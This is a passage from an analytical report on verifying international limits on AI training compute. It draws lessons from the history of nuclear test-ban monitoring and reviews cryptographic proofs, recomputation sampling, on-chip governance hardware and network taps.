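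Some of the preparation needs no new technology. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that future inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. A government could follow that advice when choosing a site for its next data centre, whether or not it intends to sign a treaty.

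## Did nuclear verification research come before political demand?

Nuclear test monitoring is the best-documented case for judging whether working tools create political demand. Governments negotiated over a test ban on and off from 1958 to 1996, while the instruments for checking one improved enormously. Some demand came before the United States or the Soviet Union had paid for much research on how to verify a ban. In 1954 fallout from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and by 1957 both governments were discussing a ban.

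### The Geneva Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Khrushchev gave way, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958.

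The experts' main difficulty was underground testing. Explosions in the air or the sea give off debris, radio signals or sound, but a deep underground explosion can be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). Few people could have interpreted more data. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, write that only a few tens of institutions in the world practised seismology, and that outsiders rarely saw their paper records. *Seismograph diplomacy* explains that stations also used different instruments, which made their readings hard to compare.

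The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate. Political interest had brought the experts together, but they were short of data and trained colleagues and could not make up either shortage during their seven weeks in Geneva.

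The consensus lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American negotiators presented results from new tests in Nevada, which suggested that the planned network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Physicists at RAND had also calculated that a large underground cavity could weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

When the experts met again late that year, Barth found, they disagreed entirely along national lines. Politics does not fully explain the split, since the physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban and still defended the cavity theory. But the data left plenty of room for disagreement. From the same few explosions, the two sides derived different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of a test of Y kilotons:

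US: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as such a test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. Later formulas that Richards and Zavales quote give 3.92 for a typical one-kiloton test in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site. As far as the scales are comparable, even the Soviet scientists had underestimated the seismic signals from their own country's tests.

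### Project Vela and the growth of seismology

The US government responded by funding research. In January 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of scientists advising the White House, said that seismology had received less support than many other sciences. In March it proposed about $18 million a year for the field, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. National support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1960, so in today's money the panel wanted to raise annual support from about $8 million to about $200 million.

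Project Vela began that September. Funding for its seismic branch, Vela Uniform, grew from $10 million in its first fiscal year to an annual rate of about $66 million (over $700 million today) in the next, according to Bates's *Vela Uniform* (1961). Some of that money was for explosions and engineering. The National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* puts all federal spending on seismological research at almost $30 million in 1961, up from $0.5 million in 1957. By 1970 the government had spent $202 million (roughly $2 billion today) on seismic monitoring, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

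The money paid for about 125 standardised stations, most of them outside the US. Their earthquake records also helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics. The money paid for training too. In AIP's oral history *Charles Archambeau*, Archambeau recalled that most of his fellow students at the California Institute of Technology could not have afforded to go there on their own. He said defence contracts paid for them to work as research associates throughout their graduate studies. Money could therefore relieve the shortage of specialists, though only as fast as students could finish their degrees.

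Researchers also found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. The Geneva experts had relied on the first movement of the ground, which should be upwards at every station after an explosion but downwards at some after an earthquake. Background noise often hid this movement. The better method compares waves that travel through the Earth's interior with slower ones that spread along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger than an explosion's.

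In January 1959, the Panel on Seismic Improvement listed surface waves as promising and conservatively guessed that they would identify a quarter of the relevant earthquakes. Testing the idea required records of many more earthquakes and explosions, and strong evidence began to appear only in 1963. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level the US wanted in 1963. So the work took most of a decade, even with generous funding.

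Vela's project to test the cavity theory stopped for lack of funds, then resumed in September 1962 with a plan to prepare a cavity in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity. The delay and overspending were a sign that hiding a test would be harder than opponents of a ban had suggested.

### The 1963 inspection numbers

Better seismic data led American negotiators to accept fewer inspections. Researchers found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier, so there were fewer suspicious events to explain.

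| Date | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union that the US wanted | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12–20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 7–10 | 2–3 |

Accounts of the last round differ. Daley says the Americans wanted seven inspections and the Soviets would accept three. Richards and Zavales put those figures at eight to ten and two or three, and say that seven and three were the numbers of automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory that the Americans and Soviets, respectively, would accept. In both accounts, the American figure for inspections had fallen by at least half in three years, while the Soviet one had hardly changed. Moscow objected mainly that inspectors would spy, and more accurate seismology did not address that objection.

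By then, the main limit was political agreement, in Washington as well as Moscow. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a complete test ban even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders more eager for a deal, but they got one by leaving out the disputed ban on underground tests. In July 1963 negotiators took ten days to agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

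The treaty contained no verification system. Each side relied on its own national technical means, which for the US soon included satellites from another branch of Vela, according to DARPA's *Vela*. The treaty banned tests in space, although an American panel had warned the year before that they would be hard to detect. Governments evidently accepted weaker checks where they cared less about the risk or wanted the ban more.

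The treaty then increased the demand for research. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring a condition of their support. American intelligence also had to follow the Soviet tests that had moved underground, so it needed seismologists whether or not anyone signed another agreement. Richards and Zavales conclude that the greatest improvements came from this work after the treaty, not from the earlier negotiations.

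Good tools were not enough to produce a complete ban in the late 1960s. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The Joint Chiefs had insisted on an extensive underground testing programme to improve American weapons, and better seismometers did not make those tests less useful to the military. Research funding fell as the negotiations faded. The National Research Council records that the Pentagon research agency behind Vela cut its seismic budget from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, before adjusting for inflation.

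### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1973, seismologists from several countries held another meeting at the disarmament conference in Geneva. According to Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete and wanted a permanent group with an official mandate. The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, and by 1984 government-appointed experts from 30 states had taken part, according to the Conference on Disarmament.

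The group's task was to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Governments could support this without promising to stop testing, so the group was able to work through some of the worst years of the Cold War. It ran three worldwide trials:

- In 1984, stations sent short summaries of the signals they had detected, mainly over the telecommunications links of the world's weather services.
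- In 1991, they also sent full recordings, which four experimental data centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed.
- From 1995 to 2000, over 50 countries helped to run a single prototype centre in Arlington, which catalogued 99,212 seismic events.

Slow communications limited the early designs. In the 1970s the participants used telex at about 80 bits a second, but by 1991 they could send megabytes of recordings by satellite. Much of this improvement came from the telecommunications industry, at no cost to the verification budget. But the decision to negotiate a ban belonged to governments, which briefly returned to the question in the late 1970s and then left it until 1994.

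### The Joint Verification Experiment and the 1996 treaty

Meanwhile, Washington and Moscow had trouble checking even a looser rule. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side ratified the treaty for 16 years. American analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic readings, and the same explosion produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. By the formulas Richards and Zavales quote, a legal 150-kiloton test at the main Soviet site would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the formula for the Nevada test site to that reading would put the test at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

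The obvious remedy was to measure an explosion on site, which required the host country's permission. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, American and Soviet teams measured one nuclear test in Nevada and one at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. They lowered cables into the ground near each bomb, calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cables, and compared the results with seismic estimates. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules and ratified the 150-kiloton limit.

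Amodo cites the experiment, along with Project Vela, as a model for AI verification. It is probably the best example in this history of a technical demonstration helping to complete an agreement. But the treaty already existed, and the constraint on the demonstration was access to nuclear test sites, which required a political decision by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to admit each other's scientists.

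The end of the Cold War made a complete test ban possible. Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994, and the US signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The treaty's monitoring system drew on the earlier research. The experts' third trial was already running while the diplomats negotiated, and the monitoring system could take in stations from an existing research network, according to the NSF's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996). The trial's organisers later passed the software from their prototype centre to the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna. Many of the experts moved to the new treaty organisation or represented their governments there. Frode Ringdal, for example, was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years and then led a verification task for the treaty's preparatory commission until 2016, according to the Norwegian research institute NORSAR.

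Nobody can know how long the treaty would have taken without this preparation. But diplomats in 1958 had to argue over data from one underground explosion, while those in 1994 could choose from designs that seismologists had tested around the world. The preparation mostly saved time on research and design. The treaty's secretariat had nine people when it started work in March 1997 and only 80 monitoring stations by 2005, according to the CTBTO, which is responsible for the system. The network later grew to about 300 facilities. Building it took money and cooperation that governments had not provided before they signed.

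Even this did not produce complete agreement. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the US and China, have not done so.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The effort to verify the ban on biological weapons had no comparable success. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits by inspectors to the 1972 convention. The US rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

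Part of the problem was technical. Making a biological weapon produces no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear test, which other countries can record from thousands of kilometres away. A small sample can also grow into a dangerous stock fairly quickly, so a country could cheat by keeping very little and destroying it before inspectors arrived. Finding a fermenter would prove little, because fermenters also have civilian uses.

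Daley also blames ordinary political disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. An instrument that detected weapons work perfectly and revealed nothing else to inspectors would have given drug companies much less reason to fear for their secrets. But governments would still have had to agree which experiments with dangerous germs counted as defensive. They would also have had to settle the argument over exports, in which some developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biotechnology and Western governments wanted to keep their controls. More research money could have reduced some of these problems, but a treaty would have needed concessions on the others.

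### How far the comparison applies to AI

The nuclear history is fairly good evidence for the weak claim from the previous section, that tools should be ready in case leaders want them, but poor evidence for the strong claim that tools make leaders want an agreement. Research reduced the number of inspections the US asked for, trained a generation of seismologists and gave the negotiators of the 1990s a tested design. Each main treaty still had to wait for political change, and the wait for a complete ban lasted more than 25 years after monitoring met the 1963 standard.

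The two fields started with similar funding. American seismology received about $8 million a year in today's money before Vela. Dedicated donations to AI verification have averaged about $2–5 million a year since 2024, and private investment and general budgets add to that. AI verification has not yet had a program like Vela, whose funding jumped to an annual rate of $66 million within two years. This suggests that a government can quickly end a shortage of money once it cares about the result, although building stations, training students and making discoveries take longer.

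The Group of Scientific Experts is harder to copy. Daley calls it an imperfect model because it took two decades and worked within an established arms-control system. The group reported to a conference, and many of its members' governments already employed people who understood test-ban diplomacy. AI has no equivalent body in which American and Chinese engineers could test equipment under an official mandate.

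Seismologists also had free test data. Earthquakes happen every day, and seismologists can record the waves from other countries without asking permission, so the group could rehearse almost the whole system before a treaty existed. AI verification teams need a data centre owner's permission to run tests, so they depend on political or commercial cooperation earlier than seismologists did.

Verification research can also go out of date faster for AI than for nuclear tests. An earthquake recording from 1965 could still help a seismologist in 1990, but a network tap designed for today's chips may not fit the connections in the next generation. Some experts consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate within two years, and a research programme as slow as Vela would deliver its results long after that. AI verification may not need as long, because it can borrow much of its cryptography,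 networking equipment and secure hardware from existing industries, whereas seismologists in 1958 still lacked a reliable way to tell an explosion from an earthquake.

Daley therefore recommends short rounds of testing that engineers can revise as the technology changes. If necessary, these could start as unofficial exercises or separate ones in each country. The United States and China could later give a joint group access to a few data centres without promising to limit anything, much as governments in 1976 let seismologists design a monitoring system while continuing to test bombs.

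## Would more money speed up cryptographic proofs and recomputation?

Cryptography has recently advanced faster than the other fields that AI verification can borrow from. In 2024 researchers could prove the output of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. In November 2026 Anthropic and its partners published a system that handles a model with 400 billion weights at about 110 tokens a second. Nearly all of this progress concerns inference (running a finished model), while a rule such as State A's limit of 10^25 FLOP applies to training.

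### How to prove where an answer came from

After inspectors have tested one of State A's models, State B may want proof that a particular answer came from that model and not from a more dangerous one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai that can prove this using a single graphics processor (GPU).

The Prover first commits to the weights. It encodes them with an error-correcting code, so that changing one weight would change at least half of the encoded data. It then hashes the encoded data in blocks (a hash is a short fingerprint), hashes those hashes in pairs, repeats this until one short string is left, and publishes that string. If there are a million blocks, the Prover can later reveal one of them along with about 20 hashes, and anyone can check that the block belonged to the committed data.

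Next, the Prover writes the model's computation as equations. AI chips work with rounded decimals, but proof systems need exact whole numbers, so Sable replaces the model with a whole-number version. Multiplications and additions become equations directly, while other operations become lookups in a fixed table. Sable's numbers wrap around at about 2.1 billion, like hours on a clock, so a cheat could submit a wrong value that looks right after wrapping. Every equation therefore needs extra checks that its numbers stay in range.

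The Prover then runs the model and commits to every intermediate number. For long texts these numbers don't fit in the computer's memory, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates the numbers when it needs them again. Checking billions of equations one at a time would take too long, so the proof combines them using random numbers. For example, most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. To check that A × B = C for matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, a Verifier could redo the calculation, which takes 125 billion multiplications, or pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes 75 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Sable uses a more elaborate method called sumcheck, which leaves the Verifier even less to do. The random numbers come from hashing the Prover's commitments, so the Prover can't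 choose its answers to suit them.

Finally, the Verifier repeats the short calculations and checks a few random blocks of the committed data. This takes 19 seconds on one processor core for a prompt and answer totalling 4,096 tokens, and the Verifier never needs the weights. A true zero-knowledge proof would also mask the numbers it reveals. Sable doesn't do this yet, and Solberg calculates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

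The Prover does almost all the computation. In ordinary use, a chip discards intermediate numbers as soon as it has used them. To prove those 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights, Sable must commit to 117 billion numbers and make 108 billion table lookups. Long texts take more time per token to prove because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. One text of 16,384 tokens took Sable 1.57 times as long as four texts of 4,096.

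### The best results so far

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, hides the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it runs on one H100. The Prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and a Verifier can check it in 17 seconds.

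| System | Model | Time to prove | Memory | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 40 GB on the GPU, 108 GB in the host computer | 50 times |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 GB and 77 GB | 17 times |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | One 80 GB GPU and 290 GB | 72–94 times |

The overhead is the cost of the proof divided by the cost of running the model. FlashProve measures it against a standard fast version of the model, while Sable measures it against its own slower whole-number version. Sable's overhead would be about 90 instead of 50 against a standard version. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, that proof costs 6.4 cents.

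Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest model with published proving times, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. FlashProve's task was also easier than Maverick's size suggests, because each token uses only about 17 billion of the weights. Proving has still become much faster since 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a leading 2024 system, at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg puts zkLLM's time per weight and token at 40 to 64 times Sable's.

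These proofs also reduce accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. On the newer Qwen models, its scores on two standard tests stay within two percentage points of the originals'. FlashProve's default proof confirms only one token at the end of each 1,024-token stretch, and it can't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove ordinary rounded arithmetic instead, so that a company needn't change how it runs its model. One proof on a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

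### How far proofs of training lag behind

A training step does the same computation as inference, then runs a backward pass that computes how to change the weights, and then changes them. A large run may have millions of steps, each starting from the result of the one before.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, finds that the largest models with proved training steps have about 13 billion weights. The system used for these models, VeriLoRA, covers only fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and keeps the main model fixed. It takes about 250 seconds to prove one step. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkDL, which handles full training for networks with about 10 million weights. FlashProve's model is 40,000 times as large as those networks.

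*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of training proof that takes less computation. The Prover shows that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples the auditor chooses, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) seems to be a system of this type. It took 131 seconds to prove a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion weights, plus roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. But State B needs to know how much computing State A used to achieve the score, and the score can't show that.

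A worked example shows how far away a complete proof of a large run is. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, at an estimated cost of $60–120 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself:

3.8 × 10^25 × 5 × 10^5 = 1.9 × 10^31 FLOP.

The proof would cost $30–60 trillion at the price Meta paid for computing. Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days for the training and 92,000 years for the proof. If engineers could cut the overhead to a factor of 90, about the level of today's inference proofs, the proof would still cost $5–11 billion and take more than 16 years on the same chips. To prove the run for a tenth of what it cost, they would have to cut the original estimate by a factor of 5 million.

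### Recomputation and random samples

State B can avoid most of that overhead by checking only random samples of the work State A has committed to. It could demand a proof for each sample or have trusted computers rerun the sample, which takes less computation.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how recomputation could work. The Prover keeps all the traffic that the network taps have hashed and a list of what each stretch of it contains. When the Verifier picks a stretch, the Prover must bring the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the Prover's own facility. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and compare the results. If everything matches, they send out only a confirmation.

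If a share f of the recorded work breaks the rule, and each violation would fail its check, then n random checks catch at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of work that breaks the rule | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The probability doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so checking takes a smaller share of the computing as runs grow. A thousand checks on a run of a million segments would add 0.1 per cent to the computing.

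Sampling also makes the overhead of inference proofs much less of a problem. Suppose a company answers a billion requests of similar length a day and sets aside an extra 0.1 per cent of the computing this takes for proofs. If proving an answer takes 90 times as much computing as producing it, the company could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If one answer in a thousand came from a forbidden model, the company would almost certainly fail a check on the first day. If one in 100,000 did, the chance of failing a check would be about 10 per cent on any given day and 96 per cent over a month.

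Checking a model's work by re-running it is difficult because the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so rounding can differ between runs. That difference can change a token, and one changed token can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

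Developers can force a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a test in which this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Forcing a fixed order is harder for the largest models, because developers split single multiplications across several chips. The settings that make communication between those chips repeatable can reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 per cent.

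A verifier can also accept small differences. But if the tolerance is too strict, some honest work will fail. If one honest segment in a thousand fails by chance, a thousand checks have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. If the tolerance is too loose, a cheat can hide messages in the differences, for instance by choosing between two equally acceptable words, and could use them to coordinate secret training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests keeping such hidden traffic below 0.01 per cent of what a system could send out, unless other safeguards compensate. A data centre able to send out a terabyte a day could then send less than 100 megabytes of hidden messages. The paper's author knew of no prototype that met this standard.

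Formulas for random checks apply only to recorded work. If State A trains a model on chips whose traffic no tap has recorded, neither random checks nor a perfect cryptographic proof will reveal it. Both methods need independent evidence of everything the chips did.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combined cryptographic proofs and recomputation in a design for verifying training. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and method, then hash intermediate results during the run while taps recorded traffic between servers. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would re-run them and prove in zero knowledge that the results fit the earlier hashes. The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1's, excluding the proofs, and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away.

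That estimate is probably optimistic for the newest models. Nobody has measured the whole system, and the design leaves out models that use only some of their weights at a time, reinforcement learning, and training across several data centres. Many leading developers rely on at least one of these.

### Which shortage holds back each method

Another general grant for faster inference proofs would probably add little, because the theory is good enough and companies are already paying for the engineering. Cryptocurrency businesses were early users of zero-knowledge proofs, and by January 2023 the start-up Modulus Labs was measuring their cost for AI, in work later published as *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby et al., 2026). Fortune (2023) reported that several start-ups were pursuing the idea. Lagrange, another commercial developer, built a system called DeepProve, and Anthropic and MoonMath.ai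 now develop such systems too.

Security review may be a better use of donors' money. Designers can easily forget an equation, and a single omission may let a cheat prove something false. Solberg had to add two checks to every layer of the model to close gaps where numbers could wrap around. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the protocol, the paper and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them. AI can write many of the formal proofs, so this work mostly needs time from a few people who can tell whether a proof covers the right claim.

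Proofs of training have a different problem, because almost nobody would buy them. A customer may want evidence that an answer came from the model it paid for, and an AI company may want to know that an intruder hasn't swapped its model. Neither needs to know how many FLOP went into training, or what the provider's other chips were doing. Participants at the San Francisco workshop in May treated assurance of training as a direction for future research.

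Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems that separate teams could work on, including how to match the numbers inside a model to the packets that a network tap captures. If each problem took two people three years, at $300,000 per person-year, the programme would cost about $23 million. Donors could afford that, but the work needs people who understand both proof systems and training on thousands of chips. More money would probably speed up work on the first few problems, but then a shortage of such people would limit progress.

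Recomputation needs less new theory and more equipment. Amodo is testing it on one rack. More racks would let engineers measure how often honest work fails the check and how much a cheater can hide. They also need the tests against faked work that Baker and colleagues called for. Grants could pay for the racks and the tests now.

Money alone can't give rival states a place to run the checks, since neither trusts the other's computers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that each side bring its own machines to a sealed room, which would release a result only if the machines agree. Engineers can build and attack a mock-up of that room without a treaty, but a real one requires a state to let a rival's equipment handle its secrets.

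Zero-knowledge proofs are worth pursuing even where re-running a computation takes far less computing power, because they would remove the need for a secure room in which to re-run it. Domestic law could also create the first demand for proofs of training. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10^25 FLOP, and regulators currently rely on developers to report the total, which a proof could verify.

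## Would more money speed up chip-based and data-centre hardware?

Recomputation works only if State B has a reliable record of what State A's chips did, and that record has to come from hardware. Engineers can build the recording features into AI chips, which requires the chip makers' help, or add separate devices to existing data centres. More money would probably speed up early work on the separate devices. It would help less once the work needs experts to try to break them, and it would do little to persuade chip makers to change their products.

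### Guarantees built into the chip

FlexHEG is the most ambitious of the on-chip designs, because the chip itself would enforce an agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for proposals describes a secure processor that would hold the agreed rules and an interlock that would pass every instruction through that processor before it reached the AI chip. Other connections would give the processor the information it needed to check compliance, such as the size of a training run so far. If State A tried to train past an agreed limit of 10^25 FLOP, the processor would block the next instructions.

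The parties could change the rules later through a cryptographic procedure they all controlled, without replacing any hardware. No data would leave the chip without its owner's permission. An enclosure would disable the chip if it detected tampering, and a separate power source would keep this protection working when the chip was unplugged. The fund hoped this design would remove the need for human inspectors.

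That hope depends on the enclosure, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on guards and cameras because no enclosure is likely to be able to stop a highly capable state soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepted that a state might break into some chips, and aimed only to make this too expensive to repeat on the tens of thousands used in a leading training run.

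An enclosure that makes chips expensive to unlock could be good enough to enforce a high compute limit but useless for a low one. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt costs $20,000 and half of the attempts ruin a $30,000 chip. Unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $7 billion, which might deter a government. Unlocking 1,000 would cost only $70 million, and a thousand H100s can reach State A's limit in under ten months.

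TamperSec, which received one of the FlexHEG grants, develops enclosures of this kind. A hiring notice posted by jonathan h describes a product meant to stop attackers from extracting data or model weights, or disabling on-chip governance mechanisms. The company sought an electronic engineer, an embedded systems engineer and a business developer, so it needed customers as well as engineers. It is unclear whether any outside team has tried to break the enclosures.

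Chip makers have the most control over this route. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with network taps because the secure processor can sit beside the AI chip, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around it. Harack and colleagues say new mechanisms inside chips might require active help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia already sells Confidential Computing because customers want to protect their data, but few customers want a part that lets other governments block their work. A chip maker might lose sales by adding one. Donors can fund an open design for a secure processor, but they could hardly offer Nvidia enough to change its main product.

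### Devices added to existing data centres

Network taps need less cooperation and cost little compared with the data centre itself. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $400,000 for a $4 billion site. Taps on the optical links inside it, which carry far more data, would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $8–60 million for the same site.

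In principle, State B needs only the cheaper taps at the edge of the data centre. All instructions, inputs and results have to pass through there, so a perfect record of that traffic would account for all the data centre's work. A real record will miss a little, because a cheat can hide messages in details such as the timing of packets. Taps inside the data centre would be a second line of defence, and Cankaya suggests sampling the internal traffic at random instead of capturing all of it.

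The internal taps also involve the chip makers again, because many of the shortest links, inside a rack, are copper. A tap there has to read the signal electronically, either inside the switch that connects the chips or in a small device that refreshes the signal on the way. Only the company that makes the switch can change it. Other suppliers make the signal-refreshing devices, but these would delay every message slightly and need a new output.

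Some devices would prevent forbidden work instead of recording it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that divides a data centre into small groups of chips and limits each group's outside traffic to a rate high enough for running models but too low for advanced training. A router assigns users' requests to groups at random, which makes it harder to spread a training run across them. If the rule is "no training", the design could save the Verifier a great deal of work, because it would not have to analyse the traffic or re-run anything. However, the design would not show which model a group was running.

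### The Oxford Martin scheme

Harack and colleagues, whose first two authors work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combine narrow-purpose hardware with a data centre that both states trust. If State A and State B adopted the scheme, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Both states inspect the hardware in State A's data centres and keep monitoring it, so that State A cannot rewire it or add a hidden connection.
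2. While the chips work, verification hardware sends State B cryptographic commitments to the code, data and model weights they use.
3. State A sends the actual code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two states have built, maintain and guard together.
4. The neutral data centre checks that this material matches the commitments, then tests whether it follows the rules. State B can keep some of its tests secret.
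5. Only the result leaves the building.

The commitments in step 2 could come from Confidential Computing in chips that State A already owns, or from new networking hardware in secure enclosures. Confidential Computing would be quicker to roll out, but both states would have to trust the chip maker's security. The networking version uses mature technology and lets the states choose simpler devices they can examine, but Harack and colleagues say its cost, difficulty and timetable at full scale are largely unknown. They think states could run both at once, so that a flaw in one would not discredit the other.

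Harack and colleagues propose that the two states make the simpler devices together or test finished ones without damaging them, but Cankaya trusts no foreign-made processor even after an inspection. In Cankaya's design, each tap contains several simple processors from different supply chains, which compute the same fingerprint and compare results. State A also splits off a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that State B receives only fingerprints. This costs more per tap, but the two governments don't have to agree on a factory.

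The neutral data centre may be harder to replace with cheap duplicates. It would hold both countries' most valuable secrets, and the two governments would have to agree on a site, guards and rules of access. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for building one among the research still to do. Cankaya's sealed room avoids the need for a neutral data centre, because State A's data would never leave State A's own facility.

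### Results from Amodo's pilot

Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's engineers have published detailed results for two components but not yet for the whole system.

The first component fingerprints traffic. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. An ordinary server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, which the engineers consider realistic. It fell behind when packets were very small. A Verifier has to plan for that case because a cheat can choose to send small packets. A specialised Nvidia network processor reached only 162 gigabits a second with its built-in cryptographic hardware.

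The bench tests succeeded, but they also showed that the device needs much more work before it becomes a product. A full-sized server on every link would take up a lot of space in a data centre. If the device stored every fingerprint separately, at 16 bytes each and 32 million packets a second, the record for one link would grow by about 45 terabytes a day. Links four times as fast were coming into use during 2026, and Amodo's engineers could not easily buy suitable hardware for them. They plan to try FPGAs, which should be much smaller. More money would help pay for FPGA engineers and for fast networking equipment as soon as it went on sale.

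The second component clears a computer's memory and proves that it did so. Otherwise, State A could leave a half-trained model in memory and resume work on it between checks. The Verifier sends a short starting number, and the Prover's machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its memory. The Verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows a millisecond for each answer. In one of Amodo's tests, the processor could calculate about 40,900 values in that time, but a machine that had not stored the answer would need to calculate at least 65,536 values to produce it.

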